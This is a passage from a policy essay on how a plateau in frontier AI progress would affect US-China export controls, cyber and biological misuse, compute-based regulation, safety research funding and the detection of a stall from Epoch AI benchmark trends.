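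Epoch AI's data on the Epoch Capabilities Index give a rough idea of how long that would take. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. An American model had first passed that score in March, about four and a half months earlier, and by July the best American model was at 162.5, about five points ahead. If American progress had stopped then and Chinese developers had kept improving at the frontier's usual 14 points a year, they would have caught up before the end of November.

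Whether they would depends on the cause of the stall. If models everywhere hit the same technical limit, the difference in quality would disappear within months, but the United States would still have far more computers. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. With equally good models, the United States could run roughly seven times as many copies as China. Export controls would then limit how much AI China can use rather than how good it is. That limit would matter a lot for tasks that need millions of copies, such as checking a whole country's software for flaws, and very little for tasks that need one good answer.

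If a loss of American investment caused the stall, the case for chip export controls could get stronger. China's government might keep funding its developers after private investors elsewhere gave up, and a shortage of chips might be all that kept those developers from taking the lead. If the stall started with a war over Taiwan, neither the United States nor China could buy many new chips, and the ones already installed would become strategic assets.

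A scenario with dates would also reveal a political problem that analysts miss when they treat an investment crash and export controls as separate subjects. After a crash, American chip companies would have large stocks of unsold chips, and China would be the obvious buyer. The companies would ask for looser export controls in the same year that officials were trying to work out whether frontier AI progress had stopped for good.

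### Misuse when everyone has the best models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts and give new models to defenders first. These safeguards protect the public mainly while the companies' models are better than those anyone can download. The UK government says China leads in open-weight models, so the lag of four to five months between American and Chinese models is a rough guide to how long this advantage would last in a stall.

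Downloadable models are already useful to attackers. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws by analyzing security fixes that hadn't reached users yet. A company that makes closed models can do nothing about this because it doesn't control GLM 5.3.

But a stall would also help defenders, because the attackers' models would stop improving. For example, suppose the best model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a bank's old software, and the bank's engineers can fix 25 a month. If open-weight models match the frontier after five months, 875 flaws will remain and the bank will be in serious danger, but it will still fix them all within 40 months of the start. With rapid progress it might never finish, since each new model would find flaws that the last one missed. So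 the risk of cyberattack might be highest in the first two years of a stall and then decline, at least for organisations that can afford the repairs.

Biological misuse might not follow the same pattern, because nobody can repair the human body's vulnerability to a new virus the way engineers can permanently fix a software flaw. Vaccine factories and disease monitoring take years to build and cost money that a government might not have after a crash.

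The UK government's two slowdown scenarios show how uncertain the harm from AI would be even if progress slowed. In "Slow Burn", security measures contain most of the harm, while in "Open Frontier" many harms are hard to contain even though AI is no more capable. Most of the difference must therefore come from how widely available AI is and how people use it. The government doesn't give either outcome a probability.

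A company deciding how much to spend on safeguards would want to know more about the middle of the scenario, when its customers could switch to an equally good model that refuses less and its investors would be demanding cuts. Safeguards would still be worth having, because many criminals use whatever is most convenient and because running a very large model takes expensive hardware. But spending the same money on repairing hospital software might prevent more harm. The better choice depends on how quickly attackers switch to open models, and a scenario writer would have to state a guess about that.

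### Rules and research that assume progress

Some AI rules apply above a certain amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Compute is a convenient measure when bigger models are reliably more capable, but it could mislead in a stall.

Chips would probably keep getting cheaper. If the cost of a calculation fell by 30% a year, a training run at the threshold would cost about a sixth as much after five years, and many small companies would cross it without coming near the frontier. Developers might also learn to build equally capable models with less compute. If the amount they needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations in 2026 would take about 3 × 10^24 in 2031 and would fall below the threshold. Regulators would then spend their time on developers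 who use compute inefficiently and miss equally capable models that were trained with less.

A threshold based on what a model can do avoids this problem but has another. Companies and regulators usually test a model around the time of its release. During a stall there would be few important releases, yet people would keep finding new uses for old models by connecting them to better software and to one another. The UK government expects gains of this kind even if progress slows significantly. A model that was safe in 2027 might be unsafe in 2030, even though the model itself had not changed. To catch this, a rule would have to require tests after release, such as every year.

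Laws tied to a predicted date are harder to judge. A law that deals with present harms, such as fraud or biased hiring software, makes as much sense in a stall as in a boom. But an emergency power that parliament passed because it expected superhuman AI by 2029 could stay in force for years with nothing to apply to, and officials might start using it for something else. Legislators could make such powers depend on a test result instead of a date, or give them an expiry date and require a fresh vote to renew them.

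A stall would also change which safety research is worth doing. Suppose that under rapid progress, a finding about today's models has a 50% chance of still applying a year later. After five years, the chance is about 3%. If a stall raised the yearly figure to 90%, the five-year chance would be 59%. Slow, careful work on how models reason would become much more worthwhile, as would training new researchers. A programme that relied on future AI to solve the hardest problems would need another approach, because that AI would never be built.

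Research directors can't plan for the extra time a stall would give them unless they also know whether they will have funding. The British government's scenarios differ on whether slow progress would help safety researchers or cost them their funding. Both could happen in turn. A laboratory might lose half its staff in the first year of a stall and then spend the next four doing unusually good work with those who stayed. A director who expected that, rather than only the extra time, would build up savings now and protect the people who would be hardest to replace.

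### What ordinary planning can handle

Businesses and investors are used to disappointment and can deal with it without a written scenario. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, new owners bought fibre-optic networks cheaply out of bankruptcy and ran them for many years. The same could happen to data centres. Investors are already cautious. 凤凰网 reported that worries about borrowing costs and AI companies' profits had pushed down chip shares and the bonds of the data-centre company CoreWeave during the IMF's October meeting. It also reported that two Australian data-centre companies had postponed their flotations.

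This is a good answer for shareholders and most lenders, who chose the risk and receive a return for it. The Bank of England's results suggest that it's also a reasonable answer for the British banking system, at least at present levels of debt. It works less well for people who never agreed to the risk, such as households that may have to pay for power lines that no longer serve anyone. Governments, which can't clear their debts in a bankruptcy court, could also suffer, since the Bank reports that investors are counting on growth from AI to keep public debt sustainable.

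Bankruptcy law could even create a danger. A court that winds up a company tries to get the most money for its creditors, and an AI company's most valuable property might be the weights of a model that can hack banks. The highest bidder might have no safety staff. Someone would have to decide whether national security officials could block the sale, and whether to compensate the creditors if they did. It would be better to settle these questions before a company runs out of money, and anyone writing a scenario that followed one insolvency from start to finish would naturally encounter them.

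Many policies for rapid progress would also be useful in a stall. The UK government warns that AI-enabled cyberattacks could cause serious harm even without dramatic gains in capability. The Bank of England wants financial companies to fix software flaws faster and to be able to recover from a severe attack. That advice is sound whether or not AI improves. Independent tests, incident reports and good records of who owns the largest data centres are also useful in either case.

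The policies that fail in a stall tend to be the ones sized or timed for growth. A power plant can be too big, a compute threshold can stop matching the systems it was meant to cover, and an export ban can outlast the lead it was supposed to protect. Other policies, such as faster vaccine production, become more useful than their designers expected. A ministry could sort its policies this way in an afternoon, and would need a detailed scenario only for those it couldn't place, probably including export controls.

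The Bank of England prepares separately for AI's failure and its success, which it would not need to do if one set of plans served for every future. Besides studying a crash, it planned to war-game a shock in which AI takes large numbers of jobs and people default on their loans, according to Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026).

### Telling a stall from a lull

People have to notice a stall before they can act on it, and its early signs would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary gap between releases. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Thirteen models set records between then and June 2026, on average every 53 days, and the longest gap between two records was 104 days. Four months without a new record would exceed that gap and might lead people to declare a stall, but it could still be an ordinary delay.

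That would have been a mistake in 2023. GPT-4 scored 126.2 that March, and no model beat it until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus scored only 126.5. The frontier was flat for almost a year, and then progress got faster.

Something similar nearly happened in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI publishes a 90% range for the score of the next record model. On 1 September, the record was twelve weeks old, almost three points below the trend and close to the bottom of that range. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, about six points above the trend. A government that had declared a stall in September would have looked wrong within ten weeks.

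Fable 5.2's high score would also delay detection of a stall that began now. If no model ever beat its score of 174, the central trend would pass that score in about April 2027, and the bottom of Epoch's range, extended at its present slope, would pass it in about August. For the nine months until then, a real stall would look like a normal pause after a very good model.

Changes in the pace of AI progress become clear only in hindsight, even to specialists. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that progress had sped up after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, but those models had come out 19 months earlier. The starting point is also debatable. Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 in one analysis, with an old pace of about 8 points a year, and to September 2024 in another, with an old pace of 6. Expert estimates that differ by five months for an acceleration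 that has already happened will probably differ by more for a stall that may be about to end.

Some invented odds show how strong the evidence from a flat year would be. Suppose a stall has a 10% chance of beginning and always produces a flat year, and that a flat year has a 10% chance of happening without one. After one flat year, the chance that a stall has begun is about 53%. After two, it is 92% if flat years without a stall are independent of each other, but only 69% if one such year has an even chance of being followed by another. Two flat years may therefore not be enough evidence for a decision that is hard to reverse.

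A single index can also hide a stall in one ability, which could last for years while gains in other abilities kept the average rising. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra took the overall record with a score of 166, it led in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering.

People's own experience is no more reliable. Fable 5.2 broke the record by a wide margin, yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thought it would be little better than Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model, for most everyday uses. Many users could therefore sincerely report a stall that wasn't happening. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If results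 on those tasks improved while the index stayed flat, a company that hires people to do such work should trust the tasks over the index.

No single signal suits everyone, because mistakes harm some people more than others. It makes sense to take small steps early and to wait for stronger evidence before taking large ones. The periods in this table are a starting point for argument.

| Who decides | What to watch | What to do |
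|---|---|---|
| Model testers and regulators | Six months without a new record | Retest the models already in use |
| Bank supervisors | Falling AI revenue or data-centre rents | Ask lenders how much they could lose |
| Utilities | Developers delaying their grid connections | Postpone the next stage of construction |
| Export control officials | A shrinking gap between American and Chinese models | Review what the controls still protect |
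| Legislators and research funders | Two flat years on several different measures | Change deadlines and long programmes |

The legislator has to decide whether AI has stalled, while the bank supervisor and the utility can respond to a fall in rents or a delayed connection whatever the cause. Ten months into a stall, a minister might have to weigh a flat index, rising AI revenue, a collapsing share price and a chief executive's promise of a breakthrough by spring. Officials could practise making that decision now, but someone would first have to write a scenario covering those ten months.
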